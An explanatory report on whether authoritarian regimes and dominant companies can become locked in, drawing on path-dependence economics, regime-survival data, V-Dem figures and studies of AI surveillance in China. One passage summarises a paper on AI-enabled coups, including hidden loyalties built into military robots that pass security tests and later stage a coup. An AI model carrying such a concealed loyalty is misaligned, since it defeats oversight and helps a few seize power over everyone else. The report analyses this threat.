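# Authoritarian and corporate lock-in: how likely it is and where it may already have begun

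## What lock-in means and how to test for it

Lock-in is a situation that has become so hard to reverse that it will probably last indefinitely. Economists used the word for technical standards that people cannot easily abandon. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to governments, companies and the world order, because AI could do work that rulers and owners have always needed other people for, such as policing, soldiering and administration. Those people can refuse to do the work, and such refusals have ended regimes before.

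One recurring claim about AI and lock-in is that some regions run a serious risk of permanent authoritarian rule. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours calls the extreme case "stable totalitarianism", in which a regime keeps total control over its people for centuries or millennia. It considers this far from the most likely future but still worth guarding against. Another recurring claim is that a few companies are already partly entrenched in the AI industry. Arguments for this claim often start with market shares. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.

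What counts as evidence of lock-in depends on what the term means, and its meaning changed as people went from applying it to keyboards to applying it to governments. Neither an 83% market share nor a dictator's fortieth year in office is evidence of lock-in by itself.

### Path dependence

The economic idea behind lock-in is path dependence. The outcome of a path-dependent process depends on the order of early events, some of them accidents, so present costs and preferences do not explain it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys around 1870 because the typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. Later typewriters did not have this problem, and some came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters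 that could spell more than 70% of English words. QWERTY had only a small head start, with perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States at the beginning of the 1880s. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY.

David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists learned on QWERTY machines from the start. A typist's training had to match the office's keyboard, which David calls technical interrelatedness. The system also had economies of scale, because offices gained more from buying QWERTY machines as more typists learned QWERTY, and learners gained more from choosing QWERTY as more offices bought the machines. Retraining was expensive, so the investment in a skill was nearly irreversible. Since manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, they adopted QWERTY to suit the typists.

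*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models this kind of mechanism. Buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, gives a numerical example. At first, a buyer gets 10 points from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, and every ten adoptions add one point to a technology's value. A personal preference is therefore worth twenty adoptions. Until one technology is that far ahead, the lead changes at random. Once A leads by more than twenty, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. Knowing everyone's costs and tastes does not help an observer predict the winner. The later and better-known version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical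 Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people who foresee what others will choose have a further reason to choose it too.

Arthur's plainest illustration is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead, everybody joins it, and small inducements to individual drivers will not bring them back. Arthur wrote in 1983 that policy must then find other means. In September 1967, the Swedish state moved the country's traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night. Swedes could not have made this change as individual drivers, but they could make it as an electorate and a legislature. A claim of lock-in is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which means of escape no longer work.

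The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. By Puffert's account, they showed that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious and that its real advantage was at most 2 to 6%. Their general argument is harder to dismiss than their claims about keyboards. If the benefits of leaving a bad standard exceed the costs, someone can profit by organising the switch. If the costs exceed the benefits, staying is efficient. Puffert answers that people often cannot foresee which path will turn out best, and that path dependence also affects who wins and who loses, which the critics' framework does not address.

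For questions of power, the point about winners and losers matters most. A ruler or monopolist gains from the existing arrangement, has the resources to defend it, and can make it harder for everyone else to leave, whereas nobody owned or defended QWERTY. The critics are still right that the definition should include how hard it is to leave, because customers who could easily leave a supplier but choose to stay are not locked in.

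Arthur's reasoning also covers firms. The Santa Fe Institute's page on his work, *W. Brian Arthur*, describes how a company that gets ahead by luck or clever strategy can go on to dominate its market, as Google did over Yahoo and AltaVista, and Facebook over Myspace. The same examples also show that an early lead can be lost, since Yahoo, AltaVista and Myspace were early leaders in their markets.

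### What advanced AI might add

Lock-in to keyboard layouts and search engines lasts for decades. The much longer timescale in the AI debate comes mostly from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. 80,000 Hours calls it the most extensive discussion it has seen of how a ruler might use AI to entrench long-term control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do the intellectual work of a capable human in practically any field.

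Institutions change because founders die, successors understand the founding purposes differently, and staff lose interest or rebel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI need not change for any of these reasons. Its designers could store many digital copies of its goals and use error correction to repair any that became corrupted. AI systems could work out what those goals require in each new situation and enforce them, without ever handing over to a new generation. They conclude that such an institution could stay stable for millions of years or longer, provided that no outside power could overthrow it.

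That is a claim about what the technology would permit. It depends on AI systems doing exactly what their designers intended for an immense span of time, and on a degree of dominance no state has ever had. Others who take the idea seriously hedge it. The philosopher William MacAskill does so in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of one of his papers. He writes that institutions enforced by AGI and a global concentration of power are among the mechanisms fairly likely to become available within the lifetimes of people alive today, but that he is not very confident such events will occur.

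No government or company in 2026 comes near the standard of *AGI and Lock-in*, so a test based on that standard could not distinguish between existing cases. Partial lock-in is a more useful category for them. It is entrenchment in one country or sector that ordinary means can no longer reverse without unbearable expense or harm, but that is neither worldwide nor proven permanent. Ordinary means are elections, courts, competition and switching suppliers. Wars, revolutions and coups do not count, so a regime that only these can remove is partially locked in, even if one of them removes it next year.

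### Concentration, persistence and lock-in

Much of the evidence in this debate is about either concentration, meaning that few people hold power, or persistence, meaning that the same people have held it for a long time. Either can exist without the other, and even together they don't establish lock-in or partial lock-in, because it may still be quite possible to remove the people in power.

The Khmer Rouge controlled Cambodia as completely as any government has controlled a country, and killed about a quarter of the population. But they ruled for only four years before the Vietnamese army drove them out. Sweden's Social Democrats led the government almost without a break from 1932 to 1976, when they lost an election and left office. Their long tenure was persistence rather than lock-in, because opponents could have removed them at any election by winning more votes. Lock-in also doesn't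 require a powerful few, since the QWERTY keyboard layout is hard for its users to abandon even though nobody is in charge of it.

Stead and Hobbs make a similar distinction in their definition of extreme power concentration. An actor must acquire power through AI and use it to disempower most people, and that disempowerment must then become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Chip sales are relevant to the first condition but provide very little evidence about entrenchment. On the broadest measures, power is not yet extremely concentrated either. No country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, although almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

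### The arithmetic of lasting

A simple calculation shows how far persistence is from lock-in. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that a regime or a dominant position ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. The chance of surviving one year is therefore 1 − *h*. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Annual hazard *h* | Average duration | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
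|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 13% | practically nil |
| 2% | 50 years | 36% | about 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 61% |

Halving a regime's annual hazard of falling from 4% to 2% nearly triples the chance that it outlasts two generations of its opponents. That is an enormous difference for the people who live under it, but it is nowhere near lock-in, because a regime with a 2% hazard will still almost certainly fall within a few centuries. Evidence that AI surveillance halves the rate at which autocracies fall would therefore be alarming, but it would not prove lock-in.

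The first row also shows why age is weak evidence of lock-in. Out of a hundred regimes with a 4% annual hazard, about thirteen will last fifty years by luck alone. Anyone who looks only at those thirteen will see governments that seem unusually stable.

With a constant hazard, however small, a regime has no chance of lasting forever. Permanence requires a hazard that keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard starts at 4% a year and shrinks by a tenth of its current value every year. The yearly hazards then add up to only 0.4 over all future time, and the regime has about a 67% chance of never ending. That would meet the definition of lock-in, although in its first year the regime looked no safer than any other in the top row of the table. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this dynamic "lock-in escape velocity". A short period of entrenchment can turn into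 a longer one, as when rulers who are safe for some years use those years to make themselves safer.

The example is deliberately generous to the rulers. A real hazard fluctuates with wars, bad harvests and deaths in the leading family, and no historical series is long enough to distinguish a hazard that is falling to zero from one that is temporarily low. But researchers can examine what drives the hazard and in which direction those drivers are moving.

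### Four questions

There is no standard test for lock-in. The questions below are this report's own working test, and nobody has checked them against a large set of cases.

1. Has the position survived a serious attempt to reverse it?
2. Which means of reversal remain?
3. Is reversal becoming slower or dearer?
4. Does the holder control the means of its own replacement?

An attempt to dislodge a government or company is serious if it had the resources and the legal or physical means to succeed. Examples include an uprising that filled the capital, an election that the government lost and then annulled, an antitrust suit that went to court, and a large customer's real effort to leave. If nobody has attacked a position, outsiders can't tell whether it is very strong or weak. Even surviving a serious attempt is only moderate evidence of lock-in, because attempts fail for many reasons.

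A remaining means of reversal counts only if it works in practice. Many autocracies hold elections, so the existence of elections is not enough. A court counts if it has ruled against the holder on something important and the holder obeyed. A rival supplier counts if it could take on the customer's work at the scale required. One working means is enough to refute a claim of partial lock-in, though it does not show that the same means will still exist in ten years.

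How hard and slow a reversal would be matters mostly as a trend, because lock-in deepens as reversal gets harder and slower. In markets, the difficulty is measured by the switching cost, which is the money, time and risk of moving from one supplier to another. In politics, the measure might be the number of people who must take a risk together before a protest is safe to join. Reversal can also become slower relative to technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think it likely that advanced AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while elections, court calendars and human deliberation keep roughly their old pace. If they are right, a parliament elected every four years would see at least forty years' worth of technological change between elections. It would keep its formal powers but would always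 respond late. The forecast may well be wrong, but a milder acceleration would also leave institutions slower relative to technology.

Control over replacement is the hardest of the four to judge and probably the most important. It covers who counts the votes, appoints the judges and commands the troops and, for a company, whether would-be competitors have to buy from it. This control has rarely been complete, because rulers and companies need people to exercise it. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could stage a coup, and that heads of companies have depended on boards and executives. They fear that loyal AI systems could make such people unnecessary. The two institutions below both looked permanent in their day, but they had nothing comparable to these systems.

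### Two positions that ended

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System ran the United States' long-distance telephone network and most of its local ones, and made its own equipment. This arrangement survived a serious attempt to reverse it. In 1949 the federal government sued to separate the equipment business from the rest, but the 1956 settlement left the company intact. In most places customers could not switch because there was no other telephone line, and AT&T forbade them to attach other companies' devices to its equipment.

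AT&T could still be broken up after 1956, though an observer at the time might have thought its position permanent. The company did not control the courts, Congress or the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the industry, and the cost of competing with it was about to fall. Microwave radio let a newcomer carry calls between cities without laying cable. The commission opened the network to other makers' equipment in 1968 and approved a rival microwave route between Chicago and St Louis in 1969. The government sued again in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies. Ordinary means had worked, so the Bell System was never partially locked in, unless the thirty-five years from the first suit to the break-up were too long to bear, which is not an absurd view.

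The Soviet regime is the harder case. Suppose someone had applied the four questions to it in 1980. It had survived a civil war and a German invasion, and its troops had crushed attempts to loosen its hold on Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Ballots listed one candidate. The republics had a constitutional right to secede, but none could have used it. Open dissent led to prison, exile or a psychiatric ward, and the Communist Party chose the judges, the generals and its own next leader. Every answer would have pointed to partial lock-in. That verdict would have been correct by the definition above, since no ordinary means could have removed the party, but it would have been a poor guide to how much longer the party would rule.

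80,000 Hours names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: war and outside competition, internal resistance, and the problem of succession. In the Soviet Union, succession opened the way for the other two. Three elderly leaders died within 28 months, and in March 1985 the party followed its own procedure and chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted reform. He allowed contested elections in 1989. In 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly, and the republics began to act on a right to secede that had existed only on paper. The party had controlled the means of its own replacement until the leader it chose used them for reform. Hardliners tried to reverse the process by force in August 1991, but the troops they had sent into Moscow did not storm the Russian parliament. The Soviet Union was dissolved by the end of December, 74 years after the revolution.

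## How often authoritarian regimes have ended

The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, but most authoritarian governments fall much sooner. An estimate of how long one will last should start from how often others have ended. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, counted 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years.

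### What counts as one regime

The count depends on where one regime stops and the next begins. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the written or unwritten rules that determine which group leaders come from and who has a say over leadership and policy. A regime ends when those rules change, even if the next government is just as repressive. The Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua is one regime, although presidents and election laws changed during it, and the government of the Sandinistas, who overthrew it, is another. Although army officers or former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, their dataset splits most of that period into three regimes: populist officers and their civilian allies until 1969, a junta of senior commanders until 1971, and then Hugo Banzer's personal rule.

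An election ends a regime only if somebody outside the ruling camp wins and takes office. A regime also ends when force installs a government with different rules, or when the rulers change the rules about who can lead. Some cases require judgement. For example, when officers from one ethnic group overthrow officers from another, the dataset counts this as a new regime if ethnicity is central to the country's politics, but a researcher who disagreed would count fewer endings.

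### The yearly rate

Together, these countries spent 4,587 years under autocracy in the period. Of the 280 regimes, 54 were still in power in 2010, so 226 had ended. The average hazard rate is the number of endings divided by the number of years in which an ending could have happened:

226 ÷ 4,587 ≈ 0.049, or 4.9% a year

About one in twenty autocratic regimes (4.9%) ended each year. If that rate stayed constant, a regime would have a 60% chance of lasting another ten years and an 8% chance of lasting another fifty. Half of all regimes would end within just under 14 years, close to the median duration Geddes and colleagues observed.

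If regimes ended independently of one another, the uncertainty due to chance would put the true rate between about 4.3% and 5.6%. The actual range is wider because regimes often fall in clusters, as the communist ones did between 1989 and 1991.

The rate also varies widely by kind of regime. Where the officer corps governed as a group and could restrain its leader, about 13% of regimes fell each year. Among monarchies the rate was about 2%, though that figure rests on only twelve that fell and seven that survived. Military regimes and personal dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, together had a median duration of eight years. Regimes run by a dominant party typically lasted a little over two decades, which implies that about 3% fell each year. For a party-run state such as China, a reasonable starting estimate is therefore closer to 3% than to the average of 4.9%.

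### Rulers, regimes and autocracy itself

When a dictator falls, the regime may survive, another autocracy may replace it, or democracy may follow. In Egypt, assassins killed Anwar Sadat in 1981, and Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same ruling circle, took over. In Iran, a clerical autocracy replaced the Shah's monarchy after the 1979 revolution. In Tunisia, protesters drove out Zine Ben Ali in 2011 and democracy followed, at least for a decade.

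The three kinds of ending occur at very different rates. The table below gives yearly hazards, calculated by treating the typical durations as medians and assuming that the hazard stays constant. If half of all cases have ended after *m* years, the yearly hazard is 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*).

| What ends | Typical duration | Implied yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler's tenure | 7 years | 9% | under 1% |
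| The regime | 14 years | 5% | 8% |
| Unbroken autocracy | 23 to 28 years | 2.4% to 3% | 22% to 29% |

The range in the last row comes from two datasets that define democracy and autocracy differently. The first row leaves out rulers who died of natural causes.

Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy.

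The last row is the relevant one for a claim that a region faces permanent authoritarian rule. Evidence that dictators keep losing power does little to refute that claim if other dictators keep replacing them. Whether one particular party or family has locked itself in is a question about the regime, and the record of regimes is less favourable to the rulers.

### How regimes ended

Coups, uprisings, rebellions and invasions played a part in removing more than 80% of the personal dictatorships that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes. Military regimes more often left through elections or through rule changes they made themselves. The definition of partial lock-in does not count force as an ordinary means of reversal. Elections and courts had plainly stopped working in many of these countries, though the frequent use of force does not prove that they had in all of them. Partial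 lock-in has probably been common since 1946, and it has usually been temporary.

Democracy followed fewer than one in five of the forced endings and nearly three-quarters of the others. Force may not be the cause, because the regimes that people have to remove by force may also leave behind the worst conditions for democracy. A personal dictatorship may leave no party or professional army to run the country or guarantee a bargain. Leaders of these regimes also have more reason to hold on to power, because 69% of those who lost it faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes.

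Authoritarian regimes that collapsed were more likely to give way to democracy after the Cold War ended. Based on the record since 1990, Geddes and colleagues expected about two-thirds of collapsing party regimes and half of collapsing personal dictatorships to become democracies. They thought the Arab uprisings would lead to democracy less often because so many involved violence.

### How many autocracies there are now

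The dataset stops in 2010. Much of the debate about the present relies on Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. The experts answer narrow questions, such as how far a government censors the media, rather than rating democracy as a whole. Each question has a scale with a written definition for each step. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues) describes how a statistical model then combines the answers. The model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others and gives less weight to experts whose ratings differ from everyone else's.

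V-Dem builds its Electoral Democracy Index from five components. Two record facts about who may vote and whether officials are elected. The other three rest on the experts' ratings of free association, free expression and clean elections. A further index adds checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. V-Dem also sorts countries into types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its leadership, while an electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair.

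On this basis, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are close to the line between the two, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The number of closed autocracies, the least free group, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

About 74% of the world's people, some six billion, live in autocracies. That share includes India, which has almost 1.5 billion people and which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. If India were counted as a democracy, the share would drop to about 56%.

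V-Dem also tracks changes in countries' levels of democracy. It counts a country as autocratizing if its score on the electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by more than 0.1 through a run of yearly falls, whatever level it started from. Democratization needs a rise of the same size. In March 2026, Nord and colleagues reported 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing. The number autocratizing was slightly below its 2021 peak of 50, but they warn against reading much into that. Russia and Türkiye left the list because their autocratic regimes had become stable, and later data may add countries whose decline is still too small to count.

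### The 70% success rate

The same report gives a success rate of 70% for autocracies that start to democratize, but the figure covers only ten countries, so it is limited evidence against lock-in. Of the 18 countries now democratizing, ten were autocracies when the process began, and seven of those were democracies by 2025: Bolivia, Fiji, the Gambia, Mauritius, Montenegro, the Seychelles and Timor-Leste. Benin and Thailand were still autocracies. Zambia had become a democracy in 2022 and then returned to autocracy.

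The 70% success rate therefore applies only to autocracies that had already improved enough to make the list and were still improving. It leaves out attempts that failed before reaching the threshold and attempts that stalled and dropped off the list, as Tunisia did in this edition. It also rests on only ten cases. Even if these were a random sample, which they aren't, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. None of the seven successes was in a country more populous than Bolivia, which has around 12 million people.

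The 70% figure does not apply to most autocracies, because only three of the world's 92 are currently democratizing by V-Dem's criteria. Starting to democratize is the hard step, and a government that can prevent the first real concessions never faces those odds.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined globally. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for signs of a decline using facts that require little judgement, mostly from 1980 to 2020 or 2021. They found that ruling parties had been losing elections at a fairly steady rate since the late 1990s. Winners' vote shares had, if anything, fallen in recent years. Formal limits on executive power had held steady or tightened slightly, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. The evidence on the press was mixed, since governments were jailing more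 journalists but fewer were being killed.

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between these facts and the experts' scores. Rulers may have moved to subtler methods that simple indicators don't capture. Or years of alarming news coverage may have made experts harsher, so that they now give the same conduct a lower score. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always strict, but it assumes each expert's strictness stays the same.

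V-Dem's researchers reply that pessimism would have to affect most of a country's experts, across many narrow questions, to move the overall index much. Since 2020 they have also asked new experts to rate selected years going back to 1900, which gives them a longer frame of reference. Knutsen and colleagues tested for a pessimistic bias and found no evidence of one, but they concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time, the model probably could not correct for it.

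They also object that Little and Meng are measuring something else. In the more democratic half of the scale, the two measures are only weakly correlated (0.16). Much recent backsliding has come from elected leaders who weaken courts, the press and civic groups, and the damage may not show up in election results for years.

The dispute has little effect on the 4.9% hazard, because that figure comes from dated events such as coups and lost elections. It matters more for the count of 44 autocratizing countries and the size of the global decline. The size of the decline also depends on whether the average is weighted by population. V-Dem's average score per country has fallen 10% since 2012, while its population-weighted average has fallen 30% since 2003.

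Whether incumbents still lose elections is one of the best tests of entrenchment, and Little and Meng found that on average they did. But incumbents could have stopped losing in a handful of countries even if the global average held steady, and the data don't cover the past five years.

### Bangladesh, Syria and Nepal

Three recent collapses show what control over communications can and can't do for a government in trouble.

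Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009. In July 2024, students marched against a quota system for government jobs, and police and ruling-party activists attacked them. On 18 July the government cut off almost all internet access in the country. Broadband was down for about five days and mobile data for about ten. The blackout made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for the outside world to see the killings. Detectives detained six student leaders, who then read out a statement calling off the protests, but other students carried on. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. In early August, army commanders decided their soldiers would not fire on the crowds, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India.

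In Syria, the Assad family had ruled since 1970 through several rival intelligence services and a vast network of informers. In a 2014 article, Geddes and colleagues described the regime as "falling as we write". The regime lasted another decade with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. On 27 November 2024, rebels from the north-west attacked, and by 8 December they were in Damascus. Assad's allies were weakened or busy elsewhere, and most of his badly paid conscripts did not fight. The intelligence services had terrorised civilians in government territory for decades, but the rebels had built their army outside it.

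The fall of Nepal's government in 2025 is useful evidence about shutdowns, although it does not belong in the rates above because V-Dem classes Nepal as an electoral democracy. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube, for failing to register with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption, and the ban helped bring them out to protest. On 8 September police killed 19 protesters. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. Protesters then debated on the chat platform Discord who should lead an interim government.

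The shutdown in Bangladesh at most delayed the government's fall, and the ban in Nepal made the government's situation worse. The three cases are all governments that fell, so they don't show that such measures usually fail. In Belarus, the authorities cut most internet access for about three days during the protests of August 2020, and Alexander Lukashenko is still in power. His security forces stayed loyal, whereas soldiers in Dhaka and Damascus refused to fight, which decided the outcome there.

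The two high-profile collapses of 2024 are in line with the historical rate, so they do not show that autocracies have become fragile. At an annual hazard of 4.9%, the 54 regimes in power in 2010 would produce two or three endings a year, and the 92 on V-Dem's longer list would produce four or five.

Neither Bangladesh nor Syria became a democracy at once. Nord and colleagues class both as closed autocracies in 2025, when unelected interim governments ran them. Bangladesh elected a new parliament in February 2026, too late to be included in V-Dem's count.

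### Whether mass protest still works

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 achieved their goals, twice the rate of violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 succeeded, down from a peak of about 65% in the 1990s. Over the same period since 2010, 8% of violent revolutions succeeded.

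Chenoweth thinks governments have learned to handle protest, but attributes much of the decline in protest movements' success to changes in the movements. Average peak participation in a campaign fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Movements have also come to rely more on marches, which social media makes easy to call, and less on strikes and the slow work of building organisations. If this is right, better surveillance explains only part of the decline, and movements could regain some of their earlier success.

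A lower success rate for protest campaigns does not by itself make autocracies safer, because the number of campaigns also matters. If twice as many campaigns begin and each is half as likely to succeed, protest ends as many regimes as before. Chenoweth found that more nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade.

V-Dem's figures are a stronger reason for concern. The number of democratizing countries fell from 73 in 1992 to 18 in 2012 and has hardly changed since. Part of that drop was inevitable, because many of the countries most ready for democracy had already democratized. The drop is still a reason to put the yearly chance of an autocracy becoming a democracy somewhat below its post-war average. The figures don't show whether autocratic regimes are falling less often, because one dictatorship can be replaced by another.

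## Whether AI makes authoritarian rule last longer

AI already helps some governments suppress protest, but whether it keeps them in power is much less clear. A study of police face recognition in China found that it reduces local unrest. The main cross-country study of digital repression found no reliable effect on whether regimes survive. Predictions that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent are about far more capable systems, which could do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers that every ruler has depended on.

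### The people a ruler needs

Autocrats depend on people who could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers did in Dhaka and Damascus in 2024. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence restrains every government, including those that nobody can vote out. A state that needs taxes has a reason to keep its people productive, and one that needs soldiers cannot treat their families too brutally. Soldiers can also disobey particular orders, and officials use their own judgement when they apply the law.

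Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as an example of what happens when governments depend less on their citizens. These states live off oil or other outside income rather than taxes, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could reduce that dependence much further. If AI systems did most of the economy's work, taxes on their profits could fund the state. If they also ran the police, the army and the courts, the state would need few people to enforce its decisions.

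Kulveit and colleagues think governments could drift into this position without anyone planning to oppress people. AI administration would be cheaper, and states that kept humans in charge might fall behind their rivals. Elections could continue but lose their effect, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and to carry out the law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed many human supervisors, those supervisors could refuse to cooperate.

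Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a faster and more deliberate route. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A head of state could use it to replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, for instance into military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful AI to themselves until they were strong enough to take over. Afterwards, strikes would do little harm to the new ruler, because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and he could also replace the supporters who had helped him.

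Both arguments depend on how many people AI would have to replace. A ruler would have to automate only enough of the army to defeat the rest. But people would still have to maintain the machines, supply their power and write their instructions, and they could refuse too. There would be far fewer of them, so a ruler could watch and pay them more easily, but each would also be more dangerous to him. No government in 2026 could run its army and civil service with so few people.

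### Six ways to lose power

AI's effect on a regime's survival depends on what would otherwise bring the regime down, and that has changed over time. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extends the dataset of Geddes and colleagues to 2017. Coups removed about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests removed 16%. Of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups removed about 9% and protests 23%. Protests now tie with elections as the most common way for a dictatorship to end, and many of those elections took place during or after mass protests.

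AI could help autocrats most by preventing popular revolt. Current systems can recognise faces in a crowd, search messages and identify organisers for arrest before a movement grows. The cost of watching people used to limit this kind of control. Page (2026) writes in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near its end, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. He suggests that AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

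The Stasi did not save East Germany. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime knew a great deal about its opponents, but it lacked Soviet backing and enough people willing to start a massacre. Better surveillance would not have given it either, but machines that fired on crowds could have done what too few people were willing to do.

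AI could make coups rarer or easier, depending on who controls it. Coups and elite splits both start with insiders, and AI could make insiders easier to watch. Software that read the messages of every minister and general would help a ruler spot disloyalty early, and an automated army that obeyed only the ruler would not follow a general who changed sides. The ruler would still have to trust whoever ran the software. A traditional coup needs many officers, any of whom may reveal the plot, but a plotter with automated forces might need only a few engineers who could change the machines' instructions.

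Economic failure can threaten a regime by leaving it unable to pay its soldiers. Income from an AI-run economy would offer some protection, as oil does now, but the Shah of Iran fell in 1979 and Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 despite large oil revenues. AI also needs chips and electricity, which a foreign supplier could cut off. Economic success can also end autocracies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that investment in education and the rule of law helped move South Korea and Taiwan towards democracy after two generations. A regime whose machines did the skilled work would have less reason to educate its people.

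Present AI does little to solve the problem of succession. Leaders still age and die, and surveillance may worsen the struggle to replace them, because whoever controls the files can use them against every rival. The AGI-run institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death, leaving no successor with the power to change course as Gorbachev did. Such institutions would need AI far more advanced than any that exists.

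AI protects a regime against outside force only if its enemies lag behind in military AI. Rivals can build or buy this technology too, and a regime that falls behind becomes easier to defeat. Only a world government, or a state with an overwhelming lead over all others, could rule out defeat from abroad.

### Police face recognition in China

The best evidence that present AI strengthens an autocracy's control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combined several sets of records from China. News-based data recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. A government database of almost three million contracts showed which local police and security agencies had bought from face-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

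Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been responding to the unrest rather than anticipating it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it could make the technology appear to cause unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control but which affects whether local unrest breaks out on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They used an algorithm to find the combinations of conditions, such as thunder and rain, that best predicted unrest. They then checked whether weather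 that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures where the police had already bought more AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no difference.

The result held up in several checks. AI used by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the finding isn't explained only by some places being better run. Adjusting for past police hiring hardly changed the result. But police AI was not randomly distributed, and prefectures that bought more of it may also have tightened control in other ways. The estimate is also imprecise. In the baseline version, the 95% confidence interval runs from practically no effect to a reduction of about half.

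The study offers some early evidence that AI can replace the people a ruler needs. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Software was taking over part of the surveillance, but the police still needed people to act on what it found.

Most of these incidents of local unrest never threatened the Communist Party, and Beraja and colleagues could not test whether face recognition would contain a nationwide movement or a split in the leadership. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data stop in 2020, before police could use language models to read and summarise messages in bulk, so current tools may have a larger effect.

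### Better products and exports

Chinese police spending also helped the companies that received it. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest. Within two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The economists found no sign that other AI firms lost out.

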